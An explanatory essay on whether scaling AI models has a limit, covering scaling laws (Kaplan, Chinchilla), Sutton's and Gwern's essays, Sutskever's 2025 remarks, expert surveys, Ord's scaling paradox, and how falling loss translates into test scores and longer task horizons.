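# Whether scaling up AI models has a limit beyond which other methods do better

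## What the hypothesis claims, and the terms it needs

Scaling, in artificial intelligence, means making a model more capable by enlarging it and training it on more data with more computing power, while keeping the method much the same. It has been the main route to better AI since about 2020. The hypothesis is that scaling works well only up to some point, beyond which a different way of building AI does better. People who defend or attack this hypothesis often mean different things by "limit". Some kinds of limit almost certainly exist, while others are hard even to test for.

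### What grows when a model grows

The models in question are neural networks, which are programs that turn an input into an output using a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. A language model takes in text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. During training, a program compares each prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve later predictions. The model's loss is its average error in predicting text.

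Developers can enlarge the number of parameters, the amount of training text, or the training compute, which is the total arithmetic that training takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). These do not vary freely. A rough rule ties them together:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The factor of six is the approximate number of operations that training performs per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about four more. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, fits this rule. It had 175 billion parameters, and the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), puts its training at 3,640 petaflop/s-days, or about 3.1 × 10²³ operations. Dividing that by six and by the parameter count gives about 300 billion tokens, which is the amount of text OpenAI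 reported using. A hundredfold increase in compute could mean ten times the parameters and ten times the text, so using more compute for this kind of training usually requires more text as well.

AI models use compute in pretraining, reinforcement learning (RL) and inference. In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict text of every kind. In RL, the model attempts tasks, such as a mathematics problem or a programming job, a grader scores the result, and the training program adjusts the model according to the score. Inference is the use of the finished model, including any long reasoning it writes out before it answers. Inference needs only the two operations per parameter and token that a prediction takes, but it continues for as long as the model is in use. Once a model has processed three times as many tokens for its users as it read in pretraining, inference has used as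 much compute as pretraining did. A company can therefore scale up inference compute without training a larger model, by letting its existing one reason for longer.

A recipe is the whole method for turning compute and data into a model: the architecture, the training objective, the mix of data, and the order of the training stages. Most disputes about the limits of scaling are really about one recipe, and about how much of it a developer can change before it counts as a new one.

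### Two essays behind the idea

The belief that scale matters most has an older, more general form than the claims about language models. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, drew on seventy years of AI research to argue that general methods that make use of computation eventually outperform, by a large margin, methods that build in researchers' own knowledge of a subject. The machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Search, along with learning from self-play, also succeeded in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed features.

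Sutton's explanation is that the price of computation falls exponentially. A researcher with a fixed amount of computation can improve a program only by putting knowledge into it, which helps immediately, but the gains then level off. Over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, far more computation becomes available, and an approach that can use it does better. Sutton names search and learning as the two kinds of method that seem to scale arbitrarily with computation.

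Sutton's four examples suit his thesis. They all come from fields where a score determines the winner, and he doesn't count the general methods that had plenty of compute and failed anyway. More importantly, he ranks classes of method and doesn't claim that any one general method will keep improving. In his account of speech recognition, the statistical models that first succeeded later lost ground to deep learning, which used even more computation and even less human knowledge. A reader can accept all of "The Bitter Lesson" and still expect another method to replace today's, as long as the successor uses at least as much compute.

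Gwern's 2020 essay made the narrower and bolder claim, which it calls the strong scaling hypothesis: given an architecture that scales, one can simply train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the data. Gwern based this argument on GPT-3, which was 117 times larger than its predecessor GPT-2. Gwern had expected the gains to start tailing off at around 100 billion parameters, but they did not. GPT-3 could also pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, although nobody had designed it for that. Under the weak scaling hypothesis, which Gwern attributed to the laboratory DeepMind, systems will also be large and expensive, but researchers must first invent the right algorithms piece by piece.

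Gwern argues that predicting text should lead to intelligence because of what a model has to learn to keep improving. It first learns which letters are common, then which words exist, then which words tend to appear together. Each of these reduces its loss by a large amount, and the patterns left to learn are rare and difficult. A model that always picks the right pronoun for a named person improves on one that guesses by less than 0.02 bits per character, yet any human reader would notice the difference. Tracking who is alive in a story, or knowing that ice cream in a freezer will not melt, reduces the loss even less. On this view, most of what people mean by understanding is learned in the last small reductions in loss, and a model that predicted text as well as people do would have to understand it.

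Gwern called this argument logically impeccable but never found it convincing, and the essay lists ways it could have failed. Training might have needed more text than exists. The scaling curves might have been so shallow that no feasible model would perform well. The architecture might have been unable to form abstractions, so that performance levelled off while still poor, whatever the model's size. Gwern took GPT-3 as evidence only that none of this had happened so far. Two years later, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* reported that the curves had still not bent, but allowed that scaling might "finally disappoint" in the next two years. It also predicted that parameter counts would stop rising for models that use all their parameters on every token, because existing models had been trained on too little text for their size. So even a committed advocate did not use "scaling" to mean that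 every input must grow at once.

### Sutskever's age of research

Ilya Sutskever was one of the people whose faith in scale Gwern had described. He co-founded OpenAI, was its chief scientist, and left in 2024 to found Safe Superintelligence (SSI), a research company with no product. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that the period in which scale was the answer had ended. He said the field had an age of research from roughly 2012 to 2020, when people tinkered and looked for interesting results, and an age of scaling from roughly 2020 to 2025.

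Sutskever argues that pretraining was one particular recipe. Companies could spend money on more compute, more data and a larger network, and be confident of getting a better model. They preferred this to research, which offers no such assurance. But the data for pretraining is finite, and when it runs out, developers must alter pretraining, turn to RL, or find something else. They also already use a very large amount of compute. Sutskever said a further hundredfold increase would make a model different "for sure", but he did not think it would transform everything. He expected present methods to "go some distance and then peter out".

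That last phrase misled some listeners, perhaps inevitably, since he immediately added that the methods would continue to improve. Within days he clarified on X that scaling current technology will keep bringing improvements and progress will not stall, but "something important" will still be missing, according to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025). In the interview he identified the gap as generalisation, since people learn more reliably than models do and from far fewer examples.

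Sutskever has seen a great deal from inside the field, but he offered no measurements to support this judgement. He said his remark that companies now use more compute for RL than for pretraining was based on what people say on Twitter. He also has a stake in the answer, because his company, SSI, had raised $3 billion, much less than its largest rivals, and would do better if ideas counted for more than the size of the computer. He made a fair case that they can. AlexNet, which set off the deep learning boom in 2012, ran on two graphics chips, and no experiment in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, used more than 64. Patel objected that the field accepted the transformer only as people validated it at higher and higher levels of compute. Sutskever agreed, and also granted that having much more compute helps anyone who wants to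 build the absolutely best system.

His company's later conduct fits that concession. In July 2026 SSI announced a partnership with the chip maker Nvidia that should increase its capacity to train models about tenfold, according to Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (2026). Sutskever's stated reason was that SSI now had research worth scaling up, which suggests that an idea found with little computing power may still need much more to be useful.

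### Four claims under one slogan

"Scaling has a limit" can stand for any of the following.

1. Diminishing returns: each further gain costs more than the last.
2. Shortage: an input, such as text, chips, electricity or money, runs out.
3. Ceiling: the present recipe, however far anyone scales it, stops short of advanced AI.
4. Overtaking: another method gives better results for the same compute.

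Diminishing returns are the easiest claim to establish and the easiest to read too much into. In Gwern's extrapolation from the GPT-3 results, the fitted curve gives a loss of 1.73 for GPT-3 and 1.24 for a model with a thousand times the compute. Extending the curve by another factor of a thousand gives a loss of about 0.89. The first step lowers the loss by 0.49, while the second lowers it by only 0.35 and takes a thousand times as much compute. Returns shrink all the way along this curve, but it never levels off above zero. Whether real curves do is a separate question that has to be settled by measurement. Diminishing returns from scaling also don't show that another method does better, because every known alternative might need even more compute.

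A shortage is a constraint from outside the model. If usable text runs out, pretraining on text slows down, whether or not more text would have kept improving the model. Developers can also respond by using their compute for something other than pretraining. The think tank CFG made this point when Sutskever first spoke of a plateau in pretraining. It replied that pretraining is one part of the process, that later training and computation at the time of use were bringing rapid gains, and that compute might well stay as central as before.

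People often confuse two versions of the claim that scaling has a ceiling. In the first, performance stops improving however much compute is added. In the second, performance keeps rising on most tests, but models never gain some necessary ability, such as learning a new job from a few days' experience. In his clarification, Sutskever accepts the second version and rejects the first. A rising benchmark score is therefore evidence against a plateau, but it is evidence against his view only if the benchmark measures the ability he believes is missing.

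A new method could overtake the present recipe even if the present recipe has no ceiling. Suppose the present recipe would reach advanced AI at enormous cost, and a new one would get there for a hundredth as much. Developers would switch, and the hypothesis would be right in its practical sense even though the present recipe would also have worked. The present recipe could also have a ceiling without anyone finding a better method. A new method may overtake an old one only above a certain amount of compute, called the crossover point. Below that point the new method looks worse, and a laboratory with little compute might discard it. This is one more reason why evidence that one method overtakes another doesn't show that scale has stopped mattering.

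The hypothesis also depends on what counts as another method. Between 2020 and 2025, developers moved a growing share of their effort from pretraining to RL. If the scaling recipe is "predict text, with more of everything", that move already confirms the hypothesis, since the old recipe ran into trouble and a different one took over part of its work. If the recipe is "large neural networks, trained with whatever signal is available", the move was not a change of method and doesn't confirm the hypothesis. Sutskever found the word "scaling" ambiguous, and asked whether finding a whole new way of training models would count as scaling or just as using your resources. The dispute is partly verbal, but it affects whether a company should have started looking for new methods years ago, as the first definition implies, or bought more chips, as the second does.

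### What could prove the hypothesis wrong

In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, the philosophers Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) ask what observation could refute the case for scaling. Like Gwern, they distinguish a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one, but they define the two differently. Their weak version is that loss on text the model has not seen falls along a power law as training compute grows. Their strong version is that new cognitive abilities emerge unexpectedly as loss falls.

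The weak version would fail if the measured loss flattened out or left the curve. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin still call it empirically uninteresting, because hardly anyone would care about loss if it had no connection with what a model can do. The strong version makes that connection, but it cannot fail, because its supporters do not state in advance which ability will appear, or at what size. If a larger model lacks an ability, they can always say that a still larger one will have it. Abilities are also hard to measure. An apparent leap in ability can be a product of the scoring, as when a test gives no credit for an answer that is wrong by one digit. Tests built for people may also not measure the same thing in a machine. For example, a language model's IQ score is not related to its other abilities in the way that makes a person's score informative.

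This result comes partly from the definition, because Rushing and Gomez-Lavin write unpredictability into the strong version and then find that it yields no predictions. Supporters of scaling can make predictions that could turn out false, and sometimes have. In 2020, Gwern tentatively predicted that models would beat many benchmarks, including a test of common-sense reasoning called WinoGrande, by the time they reached 10 trillion parameters. But in the same essay, Gwern answers "Not that I know of" to the question of whether anyone had predicted quantitatively where GPT-3's new abilities would appear.

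The denial of the scaling hypothesis is open to the same complaint, though the two philosophers do not press it. Failures cannot establish the ceiling claim, that the present recipe will never produce advanced AI, because the other side can always ask for another tenfold increase in scale. A single success would refute it, but only if both sides had agreed beforehand what the recipe was and what would count as advanced. Without that agreement, the critic can credit any success to a change of recipe or say that something is still missing. Sutskever's remark about a hundredfold increase is closer to testable than most because it includes a quantity, but nobody has a measure of "transformed". A version that could be refuted would have to be more specific, for example that pretraining alone, with a hundred times the compute of the largest run of 2025, will leave a model below a stated score on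 a stated test.

The other three claims are easier to test. Researchers can measure how much loss falls for each tenfold increase in compute, estimate how much text exists, and train two methods with several amounts of compute to see whether their curves cross.

### What researchers expect

The most cited survey bearing on the ceiling claim is a poll of the AI community included in a March 2025 report on the future of AI research by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main learned society. In it, 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across the whole range of mental work. Fortune (2025) contrasted this result with statements by the heads of two leading companies. OpenAI's Sam Altman had written that systems pointing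 towards AGI were "coming into view", and Anthropic's Dario Amodei thought AGI could come as early as 2026. Fortune added that such predictions help to justify the hundreds of billions of dollars going into computing hardware.

The survey had 475 participants, 67% of them from academia and 53% from North America, according to The Decoder. Some may not have answered this question, because participants chose which themes to respond to. AAAI (2025) warns of the resulting bias in its chapter on robots and other embodied systems, where only 31% took part. If the AGI theme worked the same way, the 76% is a share of only those drawn to the subject. The question also covers current AI approaches in general, though many people who quote the result speak only of language models, and respondents had to decide for themselves whether a new kind of RL would still be current. Nobody was asked whether another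 method would do better with the same compute, so the figure doesn't support the overtaking claim. The answers predate all the models of 2026.

Expert opinion on these questions also changes quickly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that in 2022 the median researcher gave even odds of human-level machine intelligence by 2060, and that a similar survey a year later put the date at 2047. Different framings of nearly the same question produced substantially different answers. The 76% is good evidence that doubt about the current approach was mainstream among academics in early 2025, but rather weak evidence about where the limit of that approach lies, if it has one.

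## How returns shrink along a scaling curve

Measurement can settle the first of the four claims, that each further gain costs more than the last, much better than a poll can. Since 2020 researchers have trained many models of different sizes and fitted scaling laws to the results. The usual law for training compute has the form

L(C) = A·C^(−α) + L0

C is the training compute, and L(C) is the loss of the best model that the recipe can produce with it. L0 is the irreducible loss, which is above zero because text is partly unpredictable. Even a reader who understood a letter perfectly could not say which name the writer will mention next. The other term, A·C^(−α), is the excess loss, which more compute can reduce. The constant A sets its size at a given amount of compute, and the exponent α sets how fast it falls. Ten times the compute multiplies the excess loss by 10^(−α), wherever on the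 curve a developer starts. Each tenfold step therefore removes the same share of the remaining excess loss, so it lowers the loss by less than the previous step did while using ten times as much compute.

### What Kaplan and Hoffmann measured

The first influential scaling laws for language models came from OpenAI. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. When only one resource limited a model's performance, loss fell as a power of that resource, with an exponent of 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for tokens and 0.050 for compute. Doubling the parameters lowered the loss by about 5%. The network's shape, such as its width relative to its depth, had little effect on the loss.

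These formulas set no lower limit on loss. Kaplan and colleagues saw no flattening in their data, but knew the curves must level off somewhere and tried to estimate where. Their laws implied that a developer with more compute needs only a little more text, so little that the loss predicted from compute eventually drops below the lowest loss predicted for that amount of text. The two predictions cross at roughly 10²⁴ operations, a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of 1.7 nats per token (a nat is a unit of information, about 1.44 bits). Kaplan and colleagues conjectured that transformers might reach their best possible performance there, and warned that the figures could be wrong by a factor of ten either way.

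The conjecture's compute figure proved too low. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates that GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations and describes the model as a clear leap in quality over GPT-3. The conjecture had assumed the supply of text would grow slowly, but developers soon began to train on far more.

Kaplan's group advised developers with ten times the compute to make the model about five times larger and train it on only about twice as much text. They favored size because, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, a larger model reaches a given loss after training on fewer tokens. They gave this advice even though, by their own exponents, loss fell faster with tokens than with parameters.

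Two years later a DeepMind team gave different advice. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best division of compute in three ways. They found the lowest loss that any run had reached at each level of compute, they compared models of many sizes at nine fixed budgets, and they fitted a single formula to all the final losses:

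L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The first term is the irreducible loss, the second is the penalty for a model of limited size, and the third is the penalty for limited training text. All three methods implied that size and text should grow roughly in proportion, so that ten times the compute allows about three times as much of each. For DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, the formula gives a loss about 0.30 above the irreducible level, of which 0.25 is due to limited text. The team's own model, Chinchilla, outperformed Gopher with the same compute, a quarter of the parameters and over four times the text. People now call the formula the Chinchilla scaling law.

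*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) reports that other groups have since also found that model size and training text should grow at roughly equal rates, although one of them found that fewer tokens per parameter are needed when the text is better. If the exponents for size and text are about equal, the best ratio of tokens to parameters hardly changes with compute. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives the common rule of 20 tokens per parameter in this way.

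Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the disagreement on the learning rate, which sets how much training adjusts the parameters at each step. Developers usually lower it during a run. Kaplan's group had used the same long schedule for all their models, so short runs ended before the learning rate had fallen, and their loss was higher than it needed to be.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this explanation by rebuilding Kaplan's experiment and correcting one thing at a time, over more than 900 training runs. They tracked the exponent that relates the best model size to compute, which Hoffmann's group had put at about 0.5. The rebuilt experiment gave about 0.85. Kaplan's group had left out the computation in the model's last layer, which is about 10% of the total in the larger models and up to 90% in the smallest.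 Counting it lowered the exponent to 0.70. Shortening the warmup, the opening phase in which the learning rate rises, lowered it to 0.60, because some small models had reached their optimal amount of training before the warmup ended. The correction that Hoffmann's group had thought essential lowered it only to 0.57. Porian and colleagues reached about 0.5 by tuning the optimiser separately for each model size, without lowering the learning rate during training.

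Shortening the warmup and tuning the optimiser reduced the loss a lot at small scale but very little at large scale, so poorly tuned small runs can make a scaling curve look steeper than it is. A scaling law describes the best results researchers have achieved at each size, so better technique can change it.

### What the next tenfold increase buys

The formula for size and text also yields a law for compute alone. If a developer always picks the best N and D for the budget, the excess loss falls with an exponent of 0.34 × 0.28 / (0.34 + 0.28), or about 0.154. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use a nearly identical law:

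L = 1070·C^(−0.155) + 1.7

It gives the following values. The last column converts the total loss into the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigns to the actual next tokens.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Excess loss | Total loss | Probability of the actual next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 0.143 | 1.843 | 15.8% |
| 10²⁶ | 0.100 | 1.800 | 16.5% |
| 10²⁷ | 0.070 | 1.770 | 17.0% |
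| no limit | 0 | 1.700 | 18.3% |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the remaining excess loss. Halving the excess takes about 87 times the compute, and halving it twice takes more than 7,500 times. Every row is an extrapolation, because training Chinchilla took only about 6 × 10²³ operations and the runs used to fit the law were even smaller.

Total loss barely changes in this table, but Kaplan and colleagues gave a good reason to track the excess loss instead. If someone appended random tokens to every passage, the total loss would rise by a fixed amount that no model could reduce, so any improvement would look smaller as a percentage even though the models had learned just as much.

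When the exponent is smaller, the same improvement takes far more compute. If the excess loss fell with Kaplan's exponent of 0.050, ten times the compute would remove only 11% of it, and halving it would take about a million times the compute. Kaplan's group also reported an exponent of 0.057, before correcting for batch size (the amount of text used for each adjustment to the model). With that exponent, halving the excess loss would take about 190,000 times the compute.

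This comparison is not quite fair to Kaplan's law, because its exponent describes the total loss. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) shows that leaving out the floor can make an exponent look less than half its true size. For example, at 10²⁰ operations, which is within the range Kaplan's group studied, the total loss under the law in the table falls with a local exponent of about 0.05, which matches theirs. The two laws therefore largely agree where Kaplan's group had data, but at larger scales Kaplan's predicts faster improvement. Between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations, it predicts an 11% fall in total loss, while the law with a floor predicts 2.3%.

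The height of the floor is uncertain because nobody can measure the unpredictability of natural language directly. Researchers estimate it by extending curves. When Barkeshli and colleagues refitted the same formula to the Chinchilla data, they got an irreducible loss of 1.82 instead of 1.69. That difference of 0.13 is almost as large as the whole excess loss in the table at 10²⁵. The exponent is more stable, with refits between 0.16 and 0.18, so each tenfold step removes 31% to 34% of the excess. There is therefore good evidence for roughly how fast returns diminish, but weaker evidence for how much improvement remains. The floor limits how well any model can predict this kind of text, but it doesn't show what a model could learn from another objective.

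### Shrinking on schedule and falling short

People use "diminishing returns" both for gains that shrink as a scaling law predicts and for gains that are smaller than it predicts. People confused the two in November 2024, when Bloomberg reported that Orion, an unfinished OpenAI model, had fallen short of the company's hopes. Econlib's *the importance of diminishing returns* took this as support for an economist's intuition that someone who has mastered ten good economics textbooks won't know ten times as much after reading a hundred more, and may not know even twice as much.

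Gwern replied in the comments that returns had diminished from the very beginning, and that developers had measured how fast and designed their models accordingly. A result would indicate a problem if it were worse than the known power laws predict, a point Gwern also makes briefly in the note *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'*. Even Gwern had used "diminishing returns" loosely, writing in the 2020 essay on the scaling hypothesis that GPT-3 "did not run into diminishing or negative returns", which is true only if the words mean falling below the trend.

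The comment then lists several things that might have happened to Orion. The training run may have broken down, which would be an engineering failure. If OpenAI used only ten times GPT-4's compute, when earlier generations had gained about a hundredfold, the scaling law would predict a modest improvement. The model might also have predicted text as well as expected while its test scores stalled, or scored well while users noticed no difference. In either case, the problem would be that lower loss did not make the model more useful. The law itself would be in doubt only if the model had trained smoothly and still predicted text worse than the curve implies. Press reports were too vague to show which of these happened.

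When a model's loss is worse than predicted, the cause may be a mistake in scaling it up, which is easy to make. Settings that suit a small model may not suit a large one. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) warn in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* that carrying them over in the obvious way does not guarantee that the larger model will beat the smaller. As a network gets wider and deeper, the signals passing through it can grow or fade until training becomes unstable or stops making progress. Some bugs also do little harm until a model is large. If a programming error leaks some information about the next token into the input, a small model may be unable to use it, but a large one can learn to rely on it and then fail when it has to generate text itself.

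A fair test of a scaling law needs a series of well-tuned smaller runs with the same recipe, a prediction made before the large run, and the large run's actual loss. Laboratories rarely publish all three for a frontier model. They also change the data mix and the later training stages between generations, so successive models do not lie on a single curve. The law fits well in smaller published experiments. Porian and colleagues found that their best losses, after tuning, were fairly consistent with a power law plus a constant minimum loss.

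### Ord's scaling paradox

A developer can follow the scaling curve exactly and still get little improvement for the added compute. This is one side of what Ord calls the scaling paradox. The products improved perceptibly from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and again to GPT-4, but each generation took about 70 times the compute of the one before. In most fields, people would expect a perceptible improvement from 70 times the resources, and would consider a method a failure if it kept needing such increases.

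Ord measures accuracy as the reciprocal of the loss and rearranges Kaplan's law to show how quickly the required resources grow with accuracy. Compute grows as the 20th power of accuracy, data as the 11th and parameters as the 13th, so doubling accuracy takes 2²⁰ times the compute, or about a million times as much. When the resources needed for a computation grow as a power of the size of the problem, that power is rarely above three for methods that computer scientists use. Ord concludes that the scaling laws are impressively smooth and long-lasting, but that they demonstrate scaling that is predictable but poor.

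The 20th power overstates how fast compute must grow, because it comes from a law without a floor on the loss. If accuracy is the reciprocal of the excess loss and the exponent is 0.155, compute grows as roughly the 6.5th power of accuracy. That is still very steep, so the conclusion holds. Barkeshli and colleagues point out that a power law with a floor bends when plotted on logarithmic scales. The bend in Hoffmann's best losses is therefore not enough to support Ord's inference that returns are even worse than a power law.

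Progress over time can be fast even when returns on compute are poor. Ord cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that training compute grew about fourfold a year while better algorithms cut the compute needed to a third, so effective compute grew about twelvefold a year. At that rate, under the law in the table, the excess loss would fall by about a third every year. Progress would slow if spending grew more slowly.

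The main reply to the paradox, which Ord presents fairly, is that a model's value need not track its loss. Customers pay for work, so if a slightly better model can do a job that the previous one could not, income may grow faster than spending even while loss falls ever more slowly. Marginal returns in money would then increase with scale, and a few companies would each invest as much as they could. Early investors also had room to spend much more, because a large company could still afford a training run thousands of times larger than any before. At the extreme, that spending might produce a system that could replace more than half of human labour.

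This reply shows only that scaling can be worth its cost. Whether it is also depends on how one measures value. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) emphasises that gains must eventually shrink on any measure with a maximum, such as the share of test questions answered correctly. Income has no such maximum. Forecasts from one curve can also miss gains that come from using a model in better ways. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calculated in 2023 that raising a computing budget from $10 million to $100 million lifted the pass rate of AI-written programs from about 65% to 75%, and that a trillion dollars would lift it only to 90%. Record pass rates were already above 90%, because users had found better ways to apply existing models.

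### Why loss follows a power law

Researchers have not settled why these curves are power laws, and the answer bears on whether anyone can change the exponent. A method that lowers only the constant A reduces the compute needed to reach every level of loss by the same factor, but halving the excess still takes 87 times the compute. A larger exponent would reduce that multiple.

According to Lavie and colleagues, the leading hypothesis is that the cause lies in the data. *Effective Frontiers* (Zou, Gong and colleagues, 2026) builds a simple theory on the idea, also found in Gwern's essay, that a model learns common patterns before rare ones. The theory assumes that text consists of independent patterns and that the kth most common pattern has a frequency proportional to k^(−s), where s is greater than 1. If a model has learned the K most common patterns, its excess loss is proportional to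 the combined frequency of the rest, which falls as K^(−(s−1)).

If s is 1.5, learning 100 times as many patterns cuts the excess loss to a tenth. But the rarest of those patterns are 100^1.5, or 1,000, times rarer than the rarest the model had learned before, so it needs about 1,000 times as much text to encounter them. Excess loss therefore falls tenfold for each thousandfold increase in text, which is a power law with an exponent of one third.

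In this theory, the exponent for model size is s − 1 multiplied by an efficiency factor. The value of s depends only on the data, while the efficiency factor depends on the architecture and cannot exceed 1. A better architecture can therefore raise the exponent, but only up to s − 1. Developers can also raise it by removing some rare patterns from the data, but the model will then never learn those patterns, so the gain is real only if nobody needs them.

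The theory derives a power law in the loss only by assuming one in the data. Zou and colleagues also treat Kaplan's and Hoffmann's advice as correct for different bottlenecks. That explanation is unnecessary, because Porian's reconstruction traced the difference between their recommendations to miscounted compute and badly chosen settings.

Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether a model's loss can follow a power law when the data does not. They built random graphs, one with about 8,000 points and 50,000 links, and produced sequences by walking from point to point along randomly chosen links. Neither the points nor the steps between them had power-law frequencies. Small transformers trained to predict the next point still had losses that followed power laws, with exponents of about 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for data.

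Heavy-tailed data is therefore not necessary for a power law, though it may still explain why the curves for language are so shallow. Estimating a fixed table of probabilities by counting gives an excess error proportional to 1/D, and the random-graph exponents are fairly close to that fast rate. As the same experiments moved from simple data towards language, the exponent for model size fell from about 0.98 for sequences that keep only the frequencies of adjacent token pairs, to 0.55 for text generated by a one-layer transformer, and to 0.50 for real text. The exponent for data stayed near 0.5 throughout. Extra parameters thus helped less when the data was more complex, which suggests that the exponent depends partly on what the model has to learn.

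The exponent also seems to depend on the training method. On real text, Barkeshli and colleagues found an exponent for model size of about 0.35 with a standard way of setting a network's initial values and learning rates, and 0.50 with a newer scheme designed for scaling up. They call this evidence preliminary, and the two sets of runs also differed in batch size and in how much text the model saw at once. They suspect that small models often could represent a better solution than training finds. If so, ideal training at every size might remove the power law in model size. But their networks had only two to four layers, and the training method may not change the exponent for frontier models.

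Hoffmann and colleagues urged developers to try to raise the exponents. They had measured 0.34 for the penalty from limited size and 0.28 for the penalty from limited text, but they cited theoretical results for simpler cases in which both exponents are one half. If a new recipe reached one half for both, the excess loss would fall with compute at an exponent of 0.25, and halving it would take 16 times the compute instead of 87.

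Ord judges that algorithmic progress has so far lowered the scaling curve's constant but has not changed its exponent. Like Sutskever, Ord points out that people learn from far less data than models do, and he takes this as a sign that better scaling is possible. This difference is weak evidence about the exponent, because either a steeper curve or a lower constant would explain it.

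## How a small fall in loss becomes a change in ability

Scaling laws describe a model's loss, which measures how well it predicts text, but users care about whether it can answer a question or finish a job. Ability can keep rising as the loss curve flattens, and it can also stall while loss falls. Judging whether scaling has diminishing returns, or whether more compute eventually stops improving performance, therefore depends partly on how loss relates to ability.

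### From loss to a test score

Suppose a test question has one correct answer, 20 tokens long, and the grader gives no partial credit. If the model's average loss on those tokens is ℓ nats, the probability that it writes exactly that answer is e^(−20ℓ). The loss halves with each row of this table.

| Loss per token of the answer | Probability of the exact answer |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.8% |
| 0.1 | 13.5% |
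| 0.05 | 36.8% |
| 0.025 | 60.7% |
| 0.0125 | 77.9% |

The score rises by 12 percentage points, then by 23, 24 and 17. If every halving takes the same multiple of compute, a plot of the score against the logarithm of compute is S-shaped. A steady fall in loss then looks like no progress, followed by rapid progress and then a slowdown. The slowdown is called saturation, and it happens because the test has few questions left for a better model to get right. Some tests saturate below 100% because their answer keys contain mistakes.

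The irreducible loss need not limit such a score, because a well-posed question determines its answer, so the loss on that answer could in principle approach zero. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, build this into a law that predicts scores directly from compute:

−log Q = A/C^α

Q is the share of correct answers, adjusted for lucky guesses on multiple-choice tests, and A and α differ from test to test. The formula gives the same S-shape as the numbers in the table. Krajewski and colleagues at Apple trained models of up to 17 billion parameters and scored them on twelve benchmarks. They fitted the formula to their smaller runs and used it to predict the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The predictions were off by 2 percentage points on average, and by 5.6 on the least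 accurately predicted benchmark, a set of school mathematics problems.

That is good evidence that scores can follow a smooth curve over a modest range. But the law assumes that a model with unlimited compute would score 100%, so the result is not evidence against a ceiling. The factor of 6.7 is also much smaller than the factor of about 70 that separated successive GPT models. Krajewski's group left out runs that scored within five points of chance, so the fit is weak evidence about tests on which models have not yet begun to improve.

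### Tasks with many steps

Saturation makes progress look slower than it is in another way. If a model gets each step of a task right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the task, it finishes n steps with probability pⁿ. It can therefore finish ln(s)/ln(p) steps with probability s, a number that *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) calls the horizon length.

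| Accuracy per step | Steps with a 50% chance of success | Steps with an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% adds less than a point to a test of single steps, but it makes the horizon, the number of steps a model has a 50% chance of completing without error, ten times longer. Each doubling of the horizon takes a smaller gain in accuracy than the last. To go from 1 step to 2, 4, 8 and 16, accuracy per step has to rise from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92% and 96%. Sinha and colleagues conclude that short tests can give an illusion of slowing progress, and that long tasks may be a better guide to economic value, since employers usually pay people for their time.

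Compounding doesn't reduce the compute needed to lower the error rate, though. The horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so doubling it means halving the error rate. If the error rate fell in proportion to excess loss, with the exponent of 0.155 from the earlier table, doubling the horizon would take 87 times the compute. Ten times the compute would extend a 69-step horizon to about 99 steps, so returns would still diminish steeply, even though the horizon has no maximum.

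Actual progress has been much faster than that. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that the length at which the best models succeed half the time had doubled about every 207 days, a factor of 3.4 a year. If error rates fell as fast as excess loss, the twelvefold yearly growth in effective compute that Ord cited would increase this length by only about 47% a year. The growth in task length therefore could not have been predicted from the loss curve, either because errors on these tasks fell much faster than excess loss or because much of the gain came from changes that the pretraining curve does not capture, such as RL.

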